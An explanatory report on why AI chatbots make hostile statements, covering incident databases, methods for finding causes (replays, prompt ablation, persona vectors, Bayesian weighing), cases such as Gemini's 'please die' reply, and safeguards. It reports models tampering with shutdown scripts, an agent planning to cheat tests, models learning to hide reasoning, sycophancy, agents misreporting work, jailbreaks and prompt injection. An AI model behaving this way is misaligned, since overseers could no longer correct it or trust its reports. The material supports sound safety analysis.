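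The software collects articles about an event for only four days and writes the summary when it first adds the entry. It will likely record a later article as a separate event. This method works better for car crashes than for chatbot faults. Anthropic needed weeks to trace the bugs that degraded Claude in 2025, so a summary of the first complaints would not have included the cause.

### How many entries there are

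In March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports (source documents), or about four reports per incident, according to an MIT tracker cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026). Since then the numbering has reached at least Incident 1783, listed on the database's *Chatbot developers* page. That is about 30% above the March count, but the comparison is rough because editors retire a number when they merge two incidents. If there are still four reports per incident, the database now holds around 7,000 reports.

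The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is more than ten times as large. It listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards when its newest entries were dated 10 November 2026. In mid-September the OECD had listed about 17,629, so the total grew by roughly 23 a day. (The methodology page gives the usual number of new entries as about 10 a day in one place and about 30 in another.)

Much of the difference in size comes from what the monitor includes. Its November entries include a forecast that AI may cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years and a report that Microsoft was lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components. Both are hazards under the OECD's definition, but nobody had yet been harmed in either case.

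Hostile statements make up a small part of the AI Incident Database. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 into ten groups. Eleven are in a group on chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal risks. Most of these involve a chatbot that allegedly helped someone plan an attack or reinforced a delusion, either of which a chatbot can do in a friendly tone. The closest to a hostile statement is probably the case of the Character.AI chatbots that reportedly exposed an 11-year-old to violent and sexual content.

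### Known and potential causes

Most entries don't establish a technical cause. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, proposed a way for experts to infer one from public reports. Their Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy has three sets of labels, for what the system was meant to do, how its makers built it and which technical failures led to the harm. An annotator works through them in that order:

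1. The reports usually reveal the goal, such as translation.
2. The annotator looks up earlier incidents with the same goal and uses them, along with expert knowledge, to infer the method.
3. The annotator then looks up incidents with the same method and infers the likely failures.

Each label comes with a passage from a report and a confidence rating. "Known" means the annotator is nearly certain, and "potential" means only that the label is more likely than usual to apply. For Yuanbao's insults, the goal and the use of a language model would be "known". Every technical cause would be "potential", because Tencent named none.

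This is an honest way to handle missing information, but if annotators guessed at the cause of an earlier chatbot's insults, their guess would become part of the evidence for the next case. Marking causes as "known" or "potential" partly protects against this, but only if people who use the labels keep the two apart.

By 2022 Pittaras and McGregor had labelled 41 incidents, or 12.4% of the database. About 51% of the labels were marked as potential rather than known. That figure understates the uncertainty about causes because it includes the goals, which are nearly always known. An average incident had 7.41 labels (1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failures), of which about 3.6 were known. If all the goals were known, then about 2.4 of the 6.2 method and failure labels were known, or 39%.

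By 2024, annotators had labelled 188 of the more than 750 incidents in the AI Incident Database, about a quarter (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). The database has more than doubled in size since then, and Krawczyk and colleagues describe the optional labels as underused and inconsistently filled in.

More labels would solve only part of the problem. Paeth and colleagues point out that the taxonomy covers technical failures, while the database also includes harm that occurred without one. If Grok's foul-mouthed panda insults a child, the model may be following xAI's instructions, in which case an annotator has no failed component to name. Even compulsory reporting would leave gaps, because a company may have kept poor logs or someone may have destroyed them.

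### Who explained the best-known cases

The table lists nine cases from earlier sections. DPD's chatbot is a borderline case because it swore and insulted the company at a customer's request.

| Date | System | Stated cause | Who stated it | Independently checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Tay | Coordinated attack by users | Microsoft | No |
| March 2016 | Sophia | None for this answer | Nobody | No |
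| February 2023 | Bing Chat | Long sessions and the user's tone | Microsoft | No |
| January 2024 | DPD's chatbot | Error after an update | DPD | No |
| May 2024 | Ecovacs vacuum cleaners | Intruder in the owner's account | Ecovacs | Partly, by reporters |
| July 2025 | Grok | Old instructions restored by an update | xAI | No |
| January 2026 | Yuanbao | Low-probability abnormal output | Tencent | No |
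| February 2026 | Yuanbao | Abnormal output in a multi-turn conversation | Tencent | No |
| February 2026 | MJ Rathbun | Agent acted without orders | Its anonymous operator | Partly, by its target |

In all eight cases with a stated cause, the explanation came from whoever made or ran the system. Outsiders have partly checked two of these explanations and fully checked none. The reporters' findings cast doubt on Ecovacs' explanation, while Shambaugh's analysis mostly supported the operator's account.

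None of the seven company explanations mentions a lasting disposition of the model. Microsoft came closest when it said that Bing's chatbot sometimes reflected the user's tone. The other explanations involve attackers, updates, an intruder or bad luck, all of which sound temporary. Companies have an interest in such explanations, because customers are more likely to return to a chatbot that had a bug than to one that is disposed to be hostile. But the companies also had the logs, and some of their explanations may be right. A disposition is also much harder to establish than a temporary cause in the day or two before a company has to respond.

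The nine cases are not a random sample. All of them attracted press attention, and cases are easier to document when the company offers an explanation. The table therefore cannot show how often each cause occurs. None of the nine cases had a full independent check, but even if the sample were random, that result would be compatible with a true rate of such checks as high as 28%, at 95% confidence.

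### When the label is wrong

The OECD monitor's entry on the dancing robot in Cupertino shows how an unsupported cause gets into a record. The entry, *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California*, also covers an event in Houston. Its AI-generated summary lists malfunction and improper operation as possible causes. But the AI-generated reasoning below the summary cites the fact that staff had to restrain the robot as a sign of "a malfunction or failure to control the AI system", and ends by calling the event an "AI malfunction".

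Haidilao had denied a malfunction and said that the robot was performing a preprogrammed dance too close to a table. In the reasoning, a statement by the restaurant about the robot's surroundings is dismissed because it "does not negate the harm caused". That is true, and the harm may be enough to call the event an incident. But the broken dishes are not evidence that the robot malfunctioned, since a dance that runs exactly as programmed can also break dishes.

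The OECD page on DPD attributes the incident to the update and omits the most important fact, that the customer had told the chatbot to swear and disregard its rules. The AI-generated reasoning also fits the case into the definition of an incident by counting damage to DPD's own reputation as a possible harm to "communities".

These labels would mislead anyone who used them to count malfunctions in the monitor. The count would include Haidilao's stored dance, DPD's weak jailbreak, Yuanbao's unexplained insults and Grok Lite's gibberish, and only the last looks like a component fault. The OECD does mark the text as AI-generated, publish the reasoning and warn that entries do not represent its official views. This lets readers of an entry's page see how weak the inference is, but people who download thousands of labels for a chart probably won't notice.

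Human editors are more cautious. Atherton and McGregor tell their editors to use words such as "reportedly" and remind researchers that an incident's title is not a finding of technical causation.

### Why the records cannot give a rate

A hostile reply usually has to spread before it reaches either record. Someone takes a screenshot, other people share it, and a journalist writes about it. Strange or funny replies from famous products are the most likely to spread this way. An insult in a private chat leaves no public trace if the customer just closes the window.

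Atherton and McGregor also expect English-language reporting, wealthy countries and prominent companies to be overrepresented. Atherton has tried to correct this by searching local media, and the results suggest that the database had been missing many incidents. His roundup for February to April 2026 describes concentrated searches of news sources and fact-checkers in the Balkans. He then worked backwards through the press in Kosovo, and at least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July concern that country, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns that such a cluster partly reflects what he chose to research. A similar search elsewhere might find just as many incidents.

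The entries also vary greatly in size. Several reports about one event belong to one incident, so a single insult and 16 hours of Grok's posts can each count as one incident.

The number of conversations is missing as well, and knowing it would not be enough. The number of hostile replies in a record, R, is roughly

R = N × p × q

where N is the number of replies the chatbot sends, p is the chance that a reply is hostile, and q is the chance that a hostile reply gets into the record. Take the chatbot from the earlier example, which sends 50 million replies a day, or about 18 billion a year, and suppose that the record contains two hostile ones. If one reply in ten million is hostile, there were about 1,800 that year and one in 900 got into the record. If the rate is one in a billion, there were only about 18, and one in nine got in. The same two entries fit both rates, although one is a hundred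 times the other.

The OECD's monitor shows incidents as a share of all AI news. That share has fallen, even though incidents seem to be getting more media attention. But it depends on how much else journalists write about AI, such as product launches and stock prices, and doesn't measure how often chatbots insult their users.

Incident records are also unreliable for comparing products, because the chance that a hostile reply gets recorded varies so much between them. Grok replies in public on X, where thousands of people may see a hateful post within minutes. A shop's chatbot replies to one customer at a time. If both sent the same number of replies and were hostile equally often, Grok would still have far more entries in the records.

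## How investigators tell the causes apart

The public record of a hostile reply is often a screenshot and a company statement. Investigators with access to the system can rerun the conversation with one part changed and see whether the hostility goes away.

Suppose the shop's chatbot has threatened the customer whose refund is late. Investigators should run the tests in order, because most of them depend on an earlier one. They should confirm that the conversation happened before replaying it, and they should include the system prompt in the replay, because without it they would not be recreating the original conversation.

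| Step | A telling result | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Authenticate the record | The operator's log contains no such reply | A fake |
| 2. Recover the full context | The user attacked the system, or a page it read contained planted text | Jailbreak or prompt injection |
| 3. Replay the whole context | The threat comes back often | Anything except a rare output or a passing fault |
| 4. Replay the last message in a fresh context | The threat disappears | Drift, or a jailbreak spread over several turns |
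| 5. Ablate prompt lines and retrieved text | The threat stops when one passage goes | Operator instructions, or prompt injection if the passage came from outside |
| 6. Roll back the build | The threat stops under the previous software | A component fault, if the model and prompt stayed the same |
| 7. Try another model | Only the original model makes the threat | A flaw in that model's training, possibly misalignment |
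| 8. Examine the model's internals | Activity linked to hostility is high even on ordinary requests | Misalignment |

(The build is the exact combination of software, model and settings that was running at the time.) Every one of these results can mislead.

### Is the record genuine?

In October 2026 a clip spread of an AI interviewer appearing to lose its temper with a job candidate. According to Entrepreneur's *This Job Candidate Spoke Total Gibberish to His AI Interviewer*, a TikTok creator who posts as The Dreadful Studio answered questions for a management job in gibberish. The avatar stopped smiling and scowled, called the interview "an absolute waste of my time" and ended it with "You are completely unqualified. Goodbye."

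Nobody appears to have established whether the creator of The Dreadful Studio's clip staged it. Entrepreneur writes only that the footage "appears to show" an AI avatar, and names neither the employer nor the company behind the interviewer. Some similar clips have proved real and others staged. Gazetteer SF's *College student's job interview goes TikTok-viral as 'creepy' AI interviewer goes haywire* traced one, in which the interviewer repeated "Vertical bar Pilates" for nearly 30 seconds, to a named student, a fitness studio and a start-up called Apriora. Software often uses a vertical bar as a separator, so the speech software may have been reading out formatting. The candidate in Upworthy's *Man sets up a 'job interview' with two AI avatars* was a comedian performing a sketch. The Dreadful Studio's clip lacks the details that made the student's easy to check, and its creator was playing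 a prank, so it is weak evidence until an employer or vendor confirms the session.

Even if the recording is genuine, it doesn't establish the cause. The vendor may have instructed the avatar to end interviews with people who don't answer, in which case investigators would only need to explain why it was rude.

Screenshots are poor evidence because anyone can edit the text of a web page in a browser before taking one. A copy of the chat on the company's own site is much better, and a matching entry in the company's logs is better still. A missing entry suggests a fake, but logs have gaps, and the company searching them would often prefer to find nothing. For the same reason, a company's admission that a reply is real is convincing.

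### Recovering the context

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies three kinds of information that investigators need: activity logs, documentation of and access to the system, and details of the tools the system used. Public databases rarely include this information because companies contribute voluntarily and much of the material is sensitive.

Investigators may also need sensitive evidence such as the model's written reasoning, if it produces any. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose reasoning included a plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping a program's tests. They also cite evidence that penalising a model for such reasoning during training can teach it to hide the behaviour, so reasoning that shows no bad intent doesn't rule it out.

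Companies need a reason to keep these records and hand them over. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. This would give someone outside the company a financial interest in finding the true cause. It would probably not help with most hostile statements, since an insult to a customer seldom leads to a major claim.

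### How many replays are enough

Investigators next give the full context to the same model many times, under the same settings. They need the original temperature and saved copies of any retrieved pages. A temperature of zero makes the results easier to repeat, but the model then gives nearly the same reply every time, so investigators cannot estimate how often a less likely reply would appear.

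Suppose 3 of 100 runs produce a threat. The best estimate of the rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 8.5%. Even the low end is about 60,000 times one in ten million, so threats are fairly common in this context, even if the company describes such outputs as rare.

A run of civil replies is harder to interpret. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no threat in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with such a result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 0.05. For small p, that gives

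p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3,000 clean runs put the rate below about one in a thousand. They cannot exclude one in ten million, which would take 30 million clean runs.

A replay that does not reproduce the hostile statement is the least informative result. The statement may have been a rare output or a fake, engineers may have since repaired the fault that caused it, or the replay may lack some of the original context. Intermittent faults are especially hard to diagnose. Anthropic, for example, found that the symptoms of one bug changed depending on which debugging tools it used.

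When investigators remove a suspected cause and the threats stop, the result may be due to chance. If 1% of replays contain a threat, an engineer who deletes a line that had no effect and replays the conversation ten times will see no threats about 90% of the time, and may wrongly conclude that the line caused them. Even 100 replays would all be free of threats 37% of the time. It takes about 300 to reduce that chance to 5%.

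### Changing one part at a time

Investigators can test whether the earlier turns mattered by sending only the customer's last message in a new chat. If the threats continue, they can rule out drift. If the threats stop, drift is a good candidate, but so is a jailbreak spread over several messages, or an abusive document that the customer pasted in earlier, and investigators have to check the log to tell which it was.

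Investigators can then remove the operator's lines and the retrieved passages one by one, as xAI said it did after Grok praised Hitler. Deleting a line also shortens the prompt and changes its style, so a careful investigator replaces it with a harmless one.

Rewording a line of the prompt can be more informative than deleting it, because it can distinguish a model that misunderstood its instructions from one that disregarded them. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind, used this method to re-examine a test by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI. Palisade had given models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. Some models tampered with the shutdown script and kept working, which looked like self-preservation.

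The DeepMind researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that it was trying to finish the problems, which it treated as its main job. When they rewrote the instructions to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini stopped interfering with the shutdown, and so did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. If these models had been trying to stay switched on, clarifying the priorities should not have been enough to stop them, so confusion about the instructions is the better explanation.

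But Palisade later reported that several models, including Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown even when instructed not to interfere. The same method would still work for hostile replies. If the shop's prompt includes instructions to keep answers short and not to let customers argue, investigators could add that politeness comes first. If the rudeness disappears, the original wording probably caused it, although the new line might also be suppressing a tendency that the model would show elsewhere.

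Companies roll back the build first because it is quick and often ends the trouble. But it is a crude test of the cause, because one release may change the serving code, the prompt and the model together. Engineers have to restore each part separately before they can call the problem a component fault.

Finally, investigators can give the same context to another company's model. If that model stays civil, the original model's training may be the cause, though the second model may just have had more safety training. If both make threats, the context may be bad enough to draw threats from almost any model, but the two can also share a weakness because developers train on much of the same web text. Investigators would still need to see hostility in fresh, unprovoked conversations before concluding that the original model is misaligned.

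### Persona vectors

All these tests examine replies. Investigators with access to the model's parameters can also look for hostility in its internal activity. Chen, Arditi and colleagues describe one method in *Persona Vectors* (2025).

1. The researchers name and describe a trait, such as "evil". Another AI model writes questions and pairs of system prompts, one prompt encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it.
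2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and a judging model checks which answers show the trait.
3. The researchers average the model's activations over each group of answers and subtract:

v = (average with the trait) − (average without it)

The result, v, is the persona vector. Unlike the Assistant Axis, it measures movement towards one particular trait.

Investigators can measure a model's position along v, the vector for a trait such as evil, just before the model writes the first word of a reply. In two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, that position correlated strongly (0.75 to 0.83) with how much of the trait the reply showed. Fine-tuning that made a model more evil also shifted its position along v.

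For the shop's chatbot, investigators would learn more from comparing readings across contexts than from a single reading. If the reading is normal for ordinary requests and jumps only when the angry exchange or the operator's text is present, the context is probably responsible. If it is high for ordinary requests too, and was lower in the previous version of the model, training has probably changed the model's disposition. A single reading is less reliable because much of the correlation came from differences between types of prompt, and it was weaker among prompts of the same type. A request for a villain's speech would presumably also raise the reading.

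### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule combines several inconclusive results. Investigators give each cause a probability before they see the evidence, called the prior. They multiply it by the likelihood, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the cause were the true one. Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities sum to 1:

P(cause | evidence) = P(cause) × P(evidence | cause) / Σ [P(cause) × P(evidence | cause)]

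Suppose unrelated users start receiving hostile replies after a release, and the replies stop when engineers remove one line of the prompt. All the priors and likelihoods here are invented.

| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of hostility across users after a release | Updated probability | Likelihood of its end when one line goes | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component fault | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
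| Operator instruction | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Outside interference | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| Drift | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Misalignment | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.007 |

For operator instruction, the first product is 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18. The five products add up to 0.294, and 0.18 / 0.294 is 0.61. The same steps with the second set of likelihoods give 0.95.

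The first observation nearly rules out interference and drift, which usually affect one conversation at a time. A fault is still possible, because a release can introduce a fault as easily as it can introduce a bad instruction. Investigators can tell these two apart by removing the line.

In this example, operator instruction remains the most probable cause even if the investigator begins by strongly suspecting the model. Swapping the priors for operator instruction and misalignment gives posterior probabilities of 0.67 for operator instruction and 0.17 for misalignment.

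### When causes combine

The calculation assumes that exactly one of the five causes applies. According to xAI's account of July 2025, two causes applied, because a faulty update restored old instructions and Grok followed them. The table would give a fault a probability of 0.03 in a case where a fault had occurred.

Investigators can fix this by adding a sixth possibility, that a fault and operator instruction combined to cause the statement. Suppose they give it a prior of 0.05, taking 0.03 from the fault and 0.02 from operator instruction, and likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.8. The posterior probability is then 0.76 for operator instruction alone and 0.20 for the combination. The total probability that a fault played some part rises to 0.23.

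Combined causes also defeat tests that change one thing at a time. If either of two prompt lines is enough to produce threats, deleting one leaves the threats in place, and both lines look innocent. If the two are harmful only together, deleting either one stops the threats, and each looks like the sole cause. Testing the combinations avoids both mistakes. Here are invented rates of hostile replies after a company changes its prompt and its model in the same week:

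| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.1% | 1% |
| New model | 0.2% | 12% |

Restoring the old prompt cuts the rate from 12% to 0.2%, and restoring the old model cuts it to 1%. The people who trained the model and the people who wrote the prompt could therefore each cite a correct measurement to blame the other group, but most of the harm came from using the new model and the new prompt together. OpenAI may have had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote OpenAI's view that changes which "had looked beneficial individually" may have caused the flattery together.

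One framework, which borrows from the study of human error in fields such as aviation, traces an incident to a chain of three types of factor instead of looking for a single cause. System factors stay the same from one use to the next, and include the training data, the training method, the system prompt and the software around the model. Contextual factors belong to the particular use, such as an ambiguous task, a broken tool or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors result from the other two types, and are failures in what the system observes, understands, decides or does.

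Suppose a planted web page makes a shop's chatbot insult a customer. The page is a contextual factor, the lack of a check on incoming text is a system factor, and following the page instead of the customer is the chatbot's cognitive error. The shop could add a check, block the page, or do both. Sorting causes into these three categories is less helpful for deciding whether a model is misaligned, because bad serving code, the operator's instructions and a disposition learned in training would all count as system factors.

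### Grading the evidence for a cause

A likelihood of 0.6 looks more precise than it is if nobody has measured it. Investigators can instead put the evidence for each cause into a rough grade, as Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, did for 20,574 sessions between programmers and AI coding agents. An AI model picked out 16,118 episodes in which the programmer had to correct the agent or push back. (The study calls these episodes "misalignment", by which it means any visible breakdown between the two, not a lasting disposition.) The model then labelled the causes and graded the evidence:

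- Direct evidence is visible in the conversation, for example when the agent states that it will skip a step.
- Contextual evidence comes from the pattern of the conversation, for example when a late reply contradicts an early instruction.
- Speculative evidence depends on assumptions about the agent's training or internal state.

The labelling model had instructions to answer "cannot determine" rather than speculate, and it gave that answer in 27% of episodes. It did so in 48% of episodes where an agent had misreported its own work, because the conversation often did not show what had happened in the files.

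A grade of "direct" can also make a finding look stronger than it is. The most common cause, at 36%, was a failure to follow a clear instruction, and 94% of those labels had direct evidence. But the label means only that the agent disobeyed for no visible reason, so the evidence shows what happened and little about why. People find causes difficult to identify too. Two human experts who separately labelled 100 episodes agreed on the cause 65% of the time and on whether the problem had been resolved 92% of the time.

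By this standard, a log that contains a jailbreak is direct evidence of the attempt. The claim that Grok's training made it easy to push towards antisemitism may be plausible, but it is still speculative.

### Gemini's "please die"

In November 2024 Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about ageing. After about 20 prompts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini AI tells the user to die*, its replies suddenly became hostile. It addressed him as "human", called him "a waste of time and resources" and ended with "Please die. Please." Information Age's *Please die Google's AI abuses grad student* reports that his sister posted screenshots and a link to the conversation on Reddit.

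The reply is almost certainly genuine, although some commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, suspected a fake. The link led to a copy of the chat on Google's own site, and Google told CBS News that the reply had violated its policies (*Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 845* uses "allegedly" and "reportedly", which is more cautious than necessary on this point.

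The context is less certain, because a shared chat need not show all of the model's input. Vice found nothing but homework in the conversation before the threat. The last prompt, which Hacker News commenters copied out, contained a true-or-false question about children in households headed by grandparents, then the start of another question, with the stray word "Listen" on a line of its own. Reddy told CBS News Detroit that "nothing" he asked should have warranted the reply, and the visible text supports him.

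Google blamed the tendency of language models to give "non-sensical responses" and said it had taken action to prevent similar ones. "Non-sensical" is a poor description because the reply was fluent and kept to one theme. Like Yuanbao's insults, it therefore cannot have come from scrambled tokens. Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* quotes a statement on X in which Google said the incident appeared to be isolated, although it was still investigating. Google did not answer specific questions from CBS News about whether a user could manipulate Gemini into such a reply.

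Outsiders proposed the theories about what caused Gemini's hostile message. Al-Sibai's *Google's Gemini Chatbot Explodes at User* mentions one about a custom persona, which Google calls a Gem. Most of the others come from Hacker News and from *Why is Gemini telling the user to die*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

| Theory | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare output | With so many users, one-in-a-million replies happen often | People reportedly got more hostile replies from the same chat |
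| Hidden audio or a custom persona | The stray "Listen"; a shared chat may omit such things | A quiz page with an audio button explains "Listen"; Google did not blame the user |
| Poisoned training data | The message reads as if someone wrote it for an AI to deliver to a human | Ordinary stories about hostile AI could supply the same wording |
| An example of verbal abuse | Earlier questions concerned abuse | The reply speaks to the reader and is not presented as an example |
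| A story in which an AI snaps after repetitive questions | Such stories are probably in the training data | Many students paste in repetitive questions without getting threats |

Drift also has some support. Niusha Shafiabady of the Australian Catholic University told Information Age that Gemini had produced text based on the conversation's negative theme. But Gemini had answered the earlier questions normally, so any drift from its usual persona must have been sudden or not visible in its earlier replies.

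For a short time, other people could continue the shared chat. PPC Land's *Google's Gemini AI model generates harmful messages urging user self-harm* reports that when one of them wrote "But I don't want to", Gemini produced three draft replies, at least one of which said it would be best for everyone if the user died. The article, which relies on posts on X, contradicts itself about whether the third draft was harmful or offered help. This was a poor test of what caused the original threat, because that threat was already in the context and the drafts show only how Gemini continued after it. A proper test would have replayed the chat only up to the last quiz question.

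Another user on X found that the hostile replies came "pretty often" when the message ended with one extra space. PPC Land does not make clear whether this meant the quiz question or later messages. If it meant the quiz question, the threat was common in that context, so a rare output is a weak explanation. An extra space could plausibly have this effect because models usually treat a space as part of the word that follows it. Text that ends in a lone space is therefore unusual in their training data, and post-training may have covered it badly.

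Google could test most of this by replaying the conversation up to the last question a few thousand times, with and without the extra space, the word "Listen" and the questions about abuse. It could also check whether the account had a custom persona or an uploaded recording. Outsiders can only paste the visible prompts into a different model, because Google has replaced the models it offered in 2024. Google also disabled further sharing and continuation of the chat, which protected users but stopped the public from replaying it. The threat is genuine and the chat shows no jailbreak, but the conversation probably made hostility much more likely than usual. The cause could have been a hidden instruction, or an odd but innocent prompt given to a model that already produced contemptuous replies easily.

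## How developers prevent and contain such cases

Google took steps to prevent further threats from Gemini but never published a cause for the first one. Companies often have to act before they know the cause, because the model can repeat a hostile reply in the meantime. But most safeguards work against only one or two of the possible causes, so a company that relies on a single safeguard may have chosen one that doesn't address the actual cause.

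### Safeguards for each cause

A bad line in a system prompt can reach every user at once. An operator can reduce this risk by having a second person review each change and by releasing it in stages. Suppose a shop's chatbot holds a million conversations a day, and a new prompt makes one in a thousand of them hostile. If the operator tries the prompt on 1% of conversations first, about ten customers get a hostile reply on the first day instead of a thousand. If staff read the complaints, ten should be enough for them to stop the release.

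Reading a prompt is a weak way to review it. None of the three lines that xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler looked dangerous. A separate piece of code had reintroduced them, and the prompt controls xAI had promised two months earlier may not have covered that code. It is safer to check the complete text the model receives and test it on a fixed set of difficult conversations, including some in which the users are already hateful. Even then, a small initial release can fail to reveal a prompt that does harm only in unusual threads.

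To detect component faults, engineers can regularly send the same prompts through the live servers and compare the model's token probabilities with those from a trusted copy. This is more sensitive than grading the finished answers, because a model often recovers from one wrong word, as Anthropic found in 2025. The check has to include every type of server, since a fault may affect only some of them. It cannot detect insults that the model generates from correctly calculated probabilities.

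Developers usually guard against jailbreaks with adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which staff or outside experts attack the system before release. Failing to find a jailbreak proves little, because the UK AI Security Institute found one for every system it tested, but the tests can measure how much effort an attacker needs. They can also draw attention away from ordinary users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the safety tests that could block a launch at the company mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user, so a chatbot that makes hostile statements to a polite customer could pass all of them.

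European law now specifies how well AI systems must withstand provocation for one kind of output. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. The ban also covers systems made for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against it. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to bypass them. Showing that a user provoked the system is therefore not enough for a provider to comply, but the system doesn't have to withstand every attack. No equivalent rule covers insults, though the same standard would suit them quite well.

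Session limits, such as the one Microsoft imposed on Bing Chat, counter drift by clearing the context before hostility can build up. They also cut off customers whose problems take more messages to solve than the limit allows. Operators can instead end a conversation when the replies start to turn hostile and transfer the customer to a member of staff, but if no one is available, the customer is left without help. Neither measure prevents hostility in an early reply, and stored memories can carry earlier content into a new chat. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made flattery worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Capping movement along the Assistant Axis avoids interrupting the conversation, but its developers tested it on natural drift only in case studies.

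Developers have to address misalignment in training. They can screen training data for insecure code, bad advice and other material that might teach the model a bad character. Chen, Arditi and colleagues used their persona vectors to flag examples likely to push a model towards an unwanted trait. But screening can't prevent a disposition that arises without bad examples, as happened when Anthropic's models learned to cheat on programming tasks. Subtly wrong advice may also get past a screen, and in OpenAI's experiments it caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice.

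In character training, the developer describes the personality it wants and rewards replies that fit the description. The training on 280 pairs of answers that removed most of Gemma's despairing replies was a small example. Such training may leave a hostile disposition in place for unusual inputs, since some models have misbehaved only when a question looked like code. The result also depends on a balance between many rewards, which a later update can upset.

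### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

OpenAI upset this balance in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A model that fuels anger could easily end up endorsing violence against whoever the user is angry with, so the case is relevant here even though the model was the opposite of hostile towards its users. OpenAI's account of how the update got through testing is also unusually detailed.

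OpenAI had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the new model generally did well in offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it while OpenAI compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. But some of the expert testers, who chat with each new model to get a feel for it, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concern was mostly about tone and style, and the hands-on testing did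 not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no release test for it. The company launched the model because of the good test results, despite the testers' vague unease.

The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault, because it measured whether users liked the replies, and most people like flattery. Training had the same weakness, because it had rewarded the same kind of approval. Users dislike insults, so an A/B test would probably reveal a model that insulted people often, but it would probably miss one that did so rarely, as small tests before a launch usually do.

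OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Changing the prompt first makes sense because it can be done in minutes, although it leaves the faulty model running. But a prompt written late on a Sunday night may get less review than any other, so companies need a rule for emergency edits as well as routine ones.

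Afterwards OpenAI committed to blocking a launch over problems of personality, reliability or deception, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had also promised changes to training methods and system prompts. The commitment to act on testers' impressions is probably the most useful for preventing hostile statements, because a tester who finds a model "a bit contemptuous" may have noticed something that no existing test measures. OpenAI's account could not yet show whether these commitments worked.

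### Filters and rare events

An output filter can stop a hostile reply whatever its cause, which makes it the most general safeguard. It has difficulty with rarity. Suppose a chatbot sends 100 million replies, of which 100 are hostile, and a filter catches 99% of hostile replies and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It stops 99 hostile replies and also blocks about 100,000 harmless ones. The share of blocked replies that are really hostile is

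(H × t) / (H × t + (N − H) × f)

where N is the number of replies, H the number of hostile ones, t the share of hostile replies that the filter catches and f the share of harmless replies that it flags. Here this is 99 / (99 + 100,000), or about one in a thousand. The filter is accurate by most standards, but harmless replies are so much more common that even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than real catches. For half of the blocked replies to be hostile, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless reply in a million.

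The effect of false alarms depends on how blocked replies are handled. If the software generates another reply, the customer waits an extra second or two, and someone who receives 50 replies a day would notice this delay about once every three weeks. If a person has to read every blocked reply for one minute, 100,000 of them take about 1,670 hours, or a day's work for more than 200 people. A second filter could check only the replies that the first one flags. If it were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, both filters would flag about 98 hostile replies and 100 harmless ones. But the mistakes would probably not be independent, because both filters could wrongly flag the same harmless reply, such as a villain's speech that a user had asked for.

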